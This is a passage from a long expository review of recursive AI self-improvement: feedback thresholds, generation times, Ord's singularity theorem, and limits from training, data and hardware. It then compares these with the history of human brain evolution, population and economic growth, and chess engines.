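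*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a reproduction number, which works like the average number of further splittings per atom in Fermi's reactor. The reproduction number is the boost that a gain in capability could give to research, multiplied by the fraction of that boost that survives testing, review and use in the next model, and divided by how much harder progress has become. Suppose a small gain could make research 1.5% more productive, 60% of that benefit gets through, and further progress becomes 1% harder. The reproduction number is then 0.9. If quicker review let 80% through, it would be 1.2, without any change in the AI's capability.

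In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing this number, just as C affects only the constant k in the standard model. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A loop can also pass the threshold without anyone noticing, because the extra acceleration is tiny at first.

Companies could also pass the threshold together when none of them would do so alone. If two labs learn from each other's work, each gain at one lab might lead to further gains 0.7 times as large at the same lab and 0.4 times as large at the other. Each lab alone would be below the threshold of 1, but together they would reach 1.1. A researcher who measured the loop inside only one company could miss this combined effect, and greater secrecy between the labs would weaken it.

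### Growth spurts and narrow progress

AI will probably be better at improving some algorithms than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could cause a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that process to a tenth, training needs 55% of the original total. If AI cuts it to a hundredth, training still needs 50.5%, and no further improvement to that process can bring the total below 50%.

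Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where answers are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster. Improvements to a network's design are harder to check. A few months of rapid gains from AI agents are therefore poor evidence of a lasting acceleration unless we know which algorithms the agents are improving.

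An acceleration could also be limited to certain abilities. The loop only requires AI to get better at finding improved algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow capability. The broad capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy don't have to improve at the same rate. AI might improve quickly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many answers, but slowly in work where success is harder to define.

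Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each further gain in efficiency improves them. If one doubling of efficiency makes AI 10% better at managing a project, the next 5% and the next 2.5%, faster doublings may not make up for the shrinking gains. Similarly, Ord argues that AI with unlimited compute might still fail at tasks where nobody can reliably rate the answers during training.

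The separation between narrow and broad progress might not last, though. An AI that was good only at research could discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while they work. Either discovery would probably help with a wide range of tasks.

### Revenue and chips

The models so far hold compute fixed, but a company with a more capable AI can earn more and buy more chips to train larger models, run more experiments or operate more AI researchers. It can also buy better training data. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of these economic loops to that of the main loop. If the main loop has a strength of 0.8 on a scale where the threshold is 1, economic loops with a combined strength of 0.3 would be enough to start an acceleration.

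AI developers don't have to wait for customers to pay, because much of their money comes from investors who expect future revenue. But this makes the loop depend on investors' confidence, and new chips still take time to make and install. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the one that runs through algorithms.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many fields of research that make one another more productive, and the economy that funds them. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields led to infinite output within six years. Infinite output is impossible,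 but the simulation shows how a little automation in other fields can strengthen a feedback loop that starts in software.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain an acceleration on its own: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements, but the order makes sense because every gain in software requires new ideas, while building another factory of an existing kind doesn't. But factories take years to build, so the chip production loop may be the slowest to start.

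### More researchers or better ones

The equation L = C × A assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In Tadepalli's own model, AI research consists of many different tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of inference compute. Doing one task extremely well only partly makes up for neglecting another. Acceleration sustains itself only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

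If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, people become the bottleneck. If more work on one task can't make up for less work on another, the limit follows Amdahl's law, and AI that can do 90% of the tasks raises total research at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's central estimate of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the limit is about 370 times the original amount if AI can do 90% of the tasks, and about six times if it can do half.

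If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the company's chips limit how much AI labour it has. For example, if AI can do every task but the company has only enough chips to do the work of 500 people, adding AI to a staff of 1,000 gives it the equivalent of 1,500 researchers. After this one-off gain, the workforce stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep speeding up even though people always do some of the tasks, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli's calibration suggests that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limiting factor. But the model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, and it still assumes that, within each task, many weak attempts can substitute for one good one.

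Ord points out that in the standard model, AI researchers become cheaper to run and so more numerous, but no individual researcher becomes smarter. He calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He suggests that it sets a rough lower limit on what could happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of cutting running costs and raising intelligence. That argument is sound if extra copies are as useful as the model assumes, but if some research problems require a smarter researcher, the model could overestimate progress.

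Forethought deals with this by counting any gain in intelligence as a doubling if it adds as much research output as doubling the number of AIs would. This keeps the equations simple, but someone still has to estimate how many extra copies a given gain in intelligence is worth. Cunningham and colleagues derive a rough estimate from earlier work by Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their figures imply that one extra ECI point is worth between 16% and 35% more copies. They warn that the calculation combines two studies with different tasks and different generations of models. Any such estimate also applies only to tasks that the weaker model can sometimes do, because running more copies won't help with a task it never succeeds at.

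## How long each round of improvement takes, and where growth would stop

The growth models in the last section treat improvement as continuous, so each gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company has to find a better method, build it into a model and put that model to work before its research speeds up, so improvement comes in rounds. Ord argues that whether growth could become infinite depends mainly on the length of these rounds (the generation time) and very little on the size of the gains.

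A smooth equation is a good approximation if the rounds are short. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to go round the loop, so the volume rises in steps too brief to matter. Rounds of AI research can last months or years, and the approximation can then be badly wrong.

### Ord's theorem

Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A² per month. If the improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after exactly one month. If it arrives once a month instead, A is only 2 after the first month, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and it passes ten trillion after six months. A is still finite at every date, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

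The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. For capability to become infinite by a certain date, infinitely many rounds have to fit in before that date. Ord calls such a date a singularity. If Tₙ is the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings, his theorem says that a singularity occurs if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

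If the round times add up to a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date and carry capability past every finite level. Capability stays below some level if the gains have a finite total, however many rounds there are. If the round times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date.

If each round of improvement is shorter than the last, the total time for endless rounds can be finite or infinite, depending on how quickly the rounds shrink. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, while the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, grows without limit.

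Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the dividing line is. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is the current capability. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second has a singularity, and its capability wouldn't become infinite for about a century. Yet if both start at 1, then after four rounds, a little over two years in, the first has reached a number with 620 digits and the second about 3.1. So a process without a singularity could be far more dangerous than one with a singularity, and the theorem is a poor guide to how fast progress would be over the next few years.

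### Faster computers that design faster computers

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early version of Chalmers's later argument about designers who run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. All the doublings together would take four years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), and speed would then be infinite.

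The table shows what happens if a doubling can't take less than a month, or less than a year.

| Years elapsed | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a one-month minimum | Speed with a one-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | no finite value | 64 | 8 |
| 5 | – | 262,144 | 16 |
| 6 | – | about 1 billion | 32 |

A one-month minimum for each doubling doesn't affect the first five, which take just under four years. After that, speed grows exponentially, doubling every month, or increasing about 4,000-fold a year. With a one-year minimum, speed only doubles each year.

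The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the argument can hold even if speed doesn't double with each generation of machines. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2, 2/4, 2/9 years and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total has no limit.

For chips, a round of improvement that takes at least a year seems much more realistic than one that takes a month. Ord points out that each doubling of chip performance has required more researchers and money than the last, and that manufacturers need time to produce a new generation, especially if it depends on a new method.

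### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the simplest growth models, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at some date. If the models allow for improvement happening in rounds, growth usually stays finite. For example, if capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it rises about 310-fold in a year, compared with threefold at a steady 10% a month. It is still finite in every month.

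In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a delay to the Jones-type model. New methods take time to deploy, so the size of the AI workforce depends on how efficient the software was some time earlier. They prove that any fixed delay removes the singularity, however high the return to research, r. With an illustrative r of 1.386 and software efficiency that initially doubles about every four and a half months, efficiency reaches infinity in under 17 months if there is no delay. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain 6.4 months later and a trillionfold gain 6.4 months after that. The proof assumes that every improvement is delayed, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements help research at once.

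These results also show why generation time differs from doubling time. If a one-month round makes a system 16 times as capable, its doubling time is about a week, but the system can't use any of that gain until the month ends. As the gain per round grows, doubling time can shrink toward zero even though each round still takes a month.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero, and expects an explosion to go through phases:

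1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. It might, for example, double every year.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so the rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster. If capability now doubled every month, a decade of progress at the old pace would take ten months.
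4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The third phase depends on each round multiplying capability by about the same factor. In Li and colleagues' model, this happens only when r is exactly 1. If r is higher, each larger workforce makes a larger percentage gain in the same three months, and growth stays faster than exponential. If r is lower, the percentage gains shrink and growth becomes slower than exponential. The return to research therefore still matters when rounds can't get any shorter.

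During the second phase, measurements might fit a curve that goes to infinity. Ord warns that no measurement over a limited range can settle whether growth will follow such a curve, because a singularity depends on all the growth still to come. Strong returns to research are evidence for an explosion, but we would also need to know how quickly the rounds were getting shorter and how short they could get.

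### What sets the length of a round

The loops that could improve AI run at very different speeds. An agent can rewrite its own harness and try the new version within seconds. But the model inside the harness stays the same, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. After that, the agent would have to wait for a better model to improve much more.

Experiments take longer. A test on a small model might finish in hours, but if a method helps only very large models, researchers have to train a large model to find that out. Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025, and developers released major new models one to two years apart, according to Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025).

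Hardware loops are slower still. AI could design a better chip for existing factories, but someone would have to manufacture, test and install it. Developing a new way of making chips takes even longer. Ord expects it to take decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest details on today's most advanced chips.

These loops run side by side, so the slowest doesn't hold up all the others. But the steps within each loop have to wait for one another, so a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, as Liu and colleagues point out. If researchers need a week to prepare a 90-day training run, and a better model cuts the preparation to a day, the round falls only from 97 days to 91. Liu and colleagues add that checking improvements may take more resources as systems advance. A company that tests each new model for dangerous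 behaviour before using it in research must also count the testing time as part of the round.

### Whether training time would block an explosion

If every improvement required a new three-month training run, AI could improve itself at most four times a year. Forethought argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In its example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, so the developer could finish the next run in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model.

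Davidson first uses a simple calculation to estimate how much retraining would slow acceleration. He assumes that without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the developer needs a sixth doubling to halve the training time rather than improve capability, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the developer now needs two. Retraining therefore causes the largest proportional delay in scenarios where progress would otherwise accelerate fastest.

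Davidson also simulated what would happen if AI took over all the research at once. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to continually retraining the AI. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the simulation.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, if the first AI took 30 days to train | With retraining, if the first AI took 100 days to train |
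|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The rows also assume different starting speeds, with the first doubling taking 1.4 months in the top row and half a month in the bottom one. In the simulation, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, a much bigger delay than the 20% in the simple calculation. This is because the simulation begins with long training runs and very fast research, as if automation had arrived suddenly. The simple calculation assumes that developers already shortened their runs as AI gradually took over the work.

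Forethought concludes that retraining would delay an explosion without preventing it. If training runs still took about three months when AI took over AI research, an explosion would probably last more than ten months. It could be shorter if large gains came from changes that don't require retraining, such as better harnesses or more efficient ways to run a model. It would last longer if developers couldn't speed up training by spreading it over more chips.

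Ord objects that training times would reach some minimum. He is surely right, but the minimum might be low. Suppose a company's first training run takes 60 days and each later one takes three quarters as long as the last. With no minimum, infinitely many runs would fit into eight months. If no run could take less than a week, the company would never make infinite progress, but after about seven months it would have a new generation of AI every week. Training time is therefore a good reason to doubt an explosion that is over in days, but a much weaker reason to doubt one that takes a year or two.

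### Where growth would stop

A minimum generation time limits how fast capability can rise, but growth could also stop at a ceiling. Ord describes several ceilings that an intelligence explosion could reach before AI reasoned perfectly, which is where discussions sometimes assume it would end.

Even a perfect reasoner would have limits. It would need experiments to learn new facts, it could lose a game if the other side had a big enough advantage, and it might be unable to predict a chaotic system. AI would reach a limit on resources first, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and expanding beyond it would be slow. All these limits are so high that they are almost no use for predicting the next few decades.

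The limits of present technology could matter much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer that physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other program on the same hardware. An AI could get past either limit by inventing a replacement, but progress might stall while it looked for one. Progress might also stall earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started the process.

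Training data could also limit growth, because much of what people know has never been written down. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord compared a superintelligence that had learned everything inside a data centre to a brilliant new graduate. It might be the best entry-level candidate for any job but not be ready to run Apple, which takes knowledge of the company's culture and relationships built up over years. He guessed that reaching a senior level could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool their experience, but none of them could learn from events that hadn't happened yet. This limit would probably slow AI's effects on the economy more than it would slow AI research, where much of the feedback comes from experiments that AI companies run themselves.

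Ord told Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one credible. Forethought sees no good reason to expect a ceiling only slightly above human ability, which would strongly support Ord's view. People are presumably just the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and there is no sign that they are close to the most intelligent possible. Forethought also expects that the first AI able to automate AI research will have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. This is a fair argument about algorithms, but it doesn't show that AI could get the data it needed to reach the same level in every field.

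The growth curve would give little warning of a ceiling. In the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so at 1% of the ceiling, growth is still at 99% of its full rate. If capability had been doubling every month, it would go from 1% to half of the ceiling in under seven months. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold would add only about ten months to the time needed to reach it.

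### The choice of scale

The choice of scale can even decide whether a curve has a singularity. Ord compares the percentage of tasks that a system gets right with its mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long something runs before it goes wrong. Suppose a system starts at 90% correct and improves by one percentage point a month. If we count the average number of tasks per failure, the same progress looks like this:

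| Month | Tasks correct | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The middle column plots as a straight line, and the last as a hyperbola with a singularity in month ten. The singularity means only that the system stops making mistakes on tasks of this kind in that month, and it could still be unable to do harder ones.

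Ord thinks METR's time horizon has a similar problem. It measures the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. An infinite time horizon would mean that the model never failed at this type of task, however long, but it might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas.

Switching to a logarithmic scale, like the one used for chess ratings, causes less trouble because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Two researchers would therefore agree about whether capability became infinite by a given date, even if only one of them used a logarithmic scale. They could disagree only if one of their scales had a maximum, as percentages do.

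Generation time avoids these problems because everyone measures time in the same way. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as a round, which isn't obvious when a company changes its models, harnesses and training methods on overlapping schedules.

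## How fast human intelligence and knowledge grew

Predicting that AI will advance faster than people did requires knowing how fast people advanced. Human ability grew through larger brains, which evolved over millions of years, and through accumulated knowledge, which built up mostly within the last ten thousand years.

### The growth of the brain

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossil skulls spanning 3.19 million years. On the trend line through these skulls, brain volume rose from about 375 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, doubling every 1.7 million years. At 25 years per generation, natural selection took about 127,600 generations to produce this change, an average gain of 0.001% per generation.

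Brain size grew unevenly. Gingerich finds little change from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, then half a million years of growth, another long pause, and growth again from about 700,000 years ago. Brains have shrunk slightly since the end of the last ice age.

From one generation to the next, brain size typically rose or fell by about 0.15 standard deviations, which is normal for living species. If it had risen every time, the whole increase would have taken fewer than 100 generations, or a little over 2,000 years. That pace probably couldn't have lasted, because larger brains need more food and make birth more dangerous. But the slow average growth is poor evidence that larger brains were hard to produce, since selection may not have favoured them consistently.

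Other researchers think brain size grew more smoothly. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues allowed for body size in a sample of 285 individuals and found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in more recent ones. This would fit a feedback loop in which larger brains supported more culture and more culture favored larger brains, but skulls alone can't establish the cause.

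### A larger brain on an old plan

Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains mainly in having more neurons and more connections between them. According to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, humans have about 86 billion neurons and chimpanzees about 28 billion. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reports that the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about twice as many neurons as that of other great apes, and that each neuron has about four times as many of the small spines through which it receives signals. But the cortex has the same layers in humans and other great apes, and researchers have not yet confirmed any type of neuron unique to humans.

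*Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* compares humans with chimpanzees and macaques and identifies brain connections unique to humans, mostly in areas associated with language and social understanding. Human brains also take longer to mature. Their neurons form connections over five to ten years, compared with months in macaques, according to *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*.

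If brain size explains most of the human advantage, AI developers might also get large gains by enlarging existing designs. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that size can't be the main explanation. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a chimpanzee-like brain only had to become four times as large, our ancestors would probably have evolved one much sooner. That is reasonable, but larger brains also need more food and make childbirth harder, which could explain the delay too.

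### What brain evolution suggests about better minds

Yudkowsky also uses the fossil record to argue that the returns to better brains did not fall steeply. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking had been worth little, natural selection would have favoured a smaller brain that used less energy. Brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, people who buy more efficient lamps may use so much more light that they spend more on lighting.

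The timing of human evolution also suggests that advances in intelligence did not become sharply harder. Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between the early ape-like *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each advance had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer. But these species are arbitrary markers, and selection for intelligence may have grown stronger over time, which would hide a rise in difficulty.

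Yudkowsky answers this with genetics. If a mutation raises the average number of surviving offspring by a fraction s, its chance of spreading through the population is about 2s. If it spreads, it takes about 2 × ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and needs about 46,000 years. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance is 0.2% and the time is about 460,000 years. If the advantages had shrunk rapidly, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

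This limits how quickly the reproductive advantage of each improvement could have fallen, but not how quickly the gains in intelligence could have fallen. Yudkowsky accepts that the two can diverge. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, for example, being slightly cleverer than a rival brings a large reproductive advantage. The argument is decent evidence against a collapse in returns between apes and humans, but it doesn't give a value for the return to AI research or show what happens above the human level.

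### How much of the advantage is culture?

Larger brains may explain less of humans' lead over other animals than they seem to. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years and that their technology advanced extremely slowly for almost all of that time. Farming, writing and cities all came within the last 10,000 years, or about 400 generations. The biggest change in that time was in how much each generation could learn from earlier ones, through a process called cumulative culture.

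Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and language lets people build on one another's discoveries, so the Moon landings don't measure how much better a single human brain is than a chimpanzee's. And if the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses only once, AI can't repeat the gain. He replies that people may be only just past the threshold. They share knowledge slowly through speech and writing, whereas AI systems might transfer whole skills. Printing also brought large gains long after people had learned to write, which is hard to explain if most of the benefit came at the start.

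The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a different objection, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology, so a few simple changes might have made them much better at both. Human ability could then have jumped because these easy improvements were still available. AI developers already try to make models good at research and programming, so they are less likely to have missed similarly easy improvements.

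Pope also argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap is a poor precedent for AI. People learn far faster within a lifetime than evolution changes their genes, but most of that learning was lost at death until culture could preserve it. AI training has no similarly fast process whose results are almost all lost. Pope's argument may exaggerate the contrast, since other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Still, both objections weaken the case for a sudden jump like the one in human history. They do much less to weaken the case that AI research could speed up steadily as AI takes over more of the work.

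### A million years of population growth

Knowledge can't be measured from fossils as brain size can, so economists use indirect evidence. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) uses population, assuming that for most of history technology determined how many people the land could feed. Its simplest model also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use every invention. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, so technology and population both grow at twice the percentage rate, which makes their growth hyperbolic.

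The table gives some of Kremer's figures, with the doubling time that each growth rate implies.

| Year | People (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,400 years |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,240 years |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 years |
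| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 years |

By 1960 population had risen about 24,000-fold and its growth rate about 6,800-fold. The two are therefore only roughly proportional, but growth clearly accelerated.

Kremer also tests the model on regions that lost contact with one another when the sea rose at the end of the ice age. The larger regions started with more people, so they should have advanced faster. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, which lacked mainland Australian tools such as the boomerang and bone needles. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. This order matches the prediction, but five cases are few, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. Researchers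 still dispute how strongly population size affects culture. Kline, Mesoudi and colleagues defend the link against critics of two early models, and point out that models with different assumptions make similar predictions.

Hyperbolic growth can't continue forever. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population data and predicted, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Growth slowed because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children, a change that Kremer's fuller model allows for, so better technology no longer automatically leads to more inventors. It could do so again with AI, if more efficient models mean that more AIs can do research.

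### Three speeds of economic growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) argues that world output grew through long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last, rather than accelerating smoothly. He fits two models to world output, measured as the number of people it could support at subsistence level. He prefers the second, which lets an old and a new way of living compete with or help each other during a transition.

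| Period | Doubling time in the first model | Doubling time in the preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Early industry | 58 years | not a separate period |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson adds an earlier period in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. In Hanson's preferred model, growth in each new period was roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as in the one before. Dividing the latest period's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors suggests that the economy could double every one to two weeks in the next period. Hanson expects that period to begin within a century if the pattern continues.

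That extrapolation relies on just three past speed-ups, one of which compares brain size with economic output. It also starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. In the preferred model, the industrial part of the economy becomes as large as the rest in 2020, and total output should then be doubling about every 12 or 13 years. According to Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling of output that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that was slower still. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, his preferred model predicted 22-fold growth in the twentieth century. The first model predicted 35-fold growth, closer to the actual 37-fold.

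### How far to trust these curves

The two histories provide less independent support for acceleration than they seem to. Hanson's figures for world output before modern times are mostly population estimates, adjusted for incomes that hardly changed. Many of these estimates come from the same sources as Kremer's. For dates before 200 BC, those sources rely on archaeological and anthropological evidence instead of censuses.

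Kremer's series begins with 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC, while a later estimate that Hanson uses is about half a million people between 1,000,000 and 500,000 BC. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foraging and early farming "pretty poor".

Errors in population estimates affect growth rates even more. Kremer's figures for AD 1 and 1000, 170 million and 265 million, imply growth of 0.04% a year. If the true population in AD 1 was half his figure, growth was more than twice as fast, and if it was double his figure, the population shrank.

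The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. Hanson's models miss the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for a hyperbola, but each has eight adjustable numbers, so a closer fit isn't surprising. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one researcher who had built such a model said that any curve can fit if nobody specifies how large the errors should be, and he doubted that "fancy math" on such bad data gives more insight than verbal argument.

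Growth has accelerated enormously since the Stone Age, and no plausible error in the data could change that. But we can't tell whether it accelerated smoothly or in jumps, and neither pattern explains the slowdown since the 1970s. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has studied these models, notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. This one might too, though a few past recoveries are weak evidence for that.

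### Which limits apply to software

Algorithmic efficiency has doubled about every nine months since GPT-2, while the world economy takes more than 20 years to double and human brain volume took 1.7 million years. These numbers measure different things, so we can't use their ratio to estimate how much faster AI could become intelligent. It is more useful to ask which causes of slow human progress also apply to AI.

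Developers can redesign an AI model, whereas farmers with surplus food could feed more children but not redesign their brains. AI also avoids the delays of birth and schooling. A three-month generation of AI would be one-hundredth as long as a human one, but 127,600 of them would still take about 32,000 years. AI would therefore need much larger gains per generation than the 0.001% that brains averaged. Such gains are realistic because developers can choose promising changes instead of waiting for random mutations, and can combine improvements that several teams found separately.

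Slow communication is another mostly human problem. Yudkowsky imagines a conversation that began 150,000 years ago, with one statement every five seconds, and would now contain about a trillion statements. In a single day, a 2013 computer processor could carry out a hundred times as many steps, each depending on the last. The comparison shows how little sequential thinking people have had time for. It doesn't mean that a computer could repeat human history in a day, because one step is far simpler than a statement.

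Experiments would still take time even if researchers thought faster. Yudkowsky suggests looking at which laboratories close at night. If researchers can go home without leaving expensive equipment idle, their own thinking is probably the bottleneck. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule their instruments around the clock, so faster thinking would help them less. AI companies also run their chips day and night, so AI research seems partly limited by its equipment too. Faster researchers would have more reason to build faster instruments, but building them would also take time.

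AI would still depend on physical resources. Human populations needed land to grow, and a growing population of AIs doing research would need chips and electricity. Better algorithms can get more work out of the same chips, just as better farming fed more people from the same fields.

Institutions limit the use of knowledge as well as its discovery. Kremer attributes Belgium's wealth to its education and social institutions, which let it use technology invented in other countries. Applying AI discoveries across the wider economy will also require people who can use them and organisations willing to change. An AI company can avoid many of the usual delays when it applies its own discoveries to its next model, but a company that discovers a drug still has to test it on patients and get regulatory approval.

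## What happened in fields where machines passed the best humans

Machines have already passed the best humans in a few fields, so we can compare how fast they improved before, at and after human level. Chess and Go have the clearest records. Forecasting and mathematics are harder to measure, but they are closer to research. Most of the important changes in those two fields came in 2026.

### Chess

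Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings, D, predicts how they will score against each other:

odds = 10^(D/400)

The odds are the ratio of the two players' expected scores, with a draw counting as half a point for each. A rating lead of 50 gives odds of 1.33 to 1, a lead of 400 gives 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives 100 to 1. Because the scale is logarithmic, a program that gains 50 rating points every year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by a third each year.

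Chess programs took about 30 years to go from club player to world champion. In 1967 Mac Hack VI, with a rating of about 1,500, became the first program to beat a person in a tournament. Belle reached master level in 1983, at about 2,250. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988 and had a rating of about 2,550. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,800. These ratings come from different lists, but they suggest an average gain of a little over 40 points a year, with no acceleration near the top, where the last 250 points took nine years.

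Faster computers account for some of this. The AI researcher Katja Grace estimated in 2013 that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades, and that roughly half of the gain came from hardware, though the evidence was noisy. Better software could make up for much slower hardware. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on specially built chips. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat a later world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while examining about 8 million a second on a PC.

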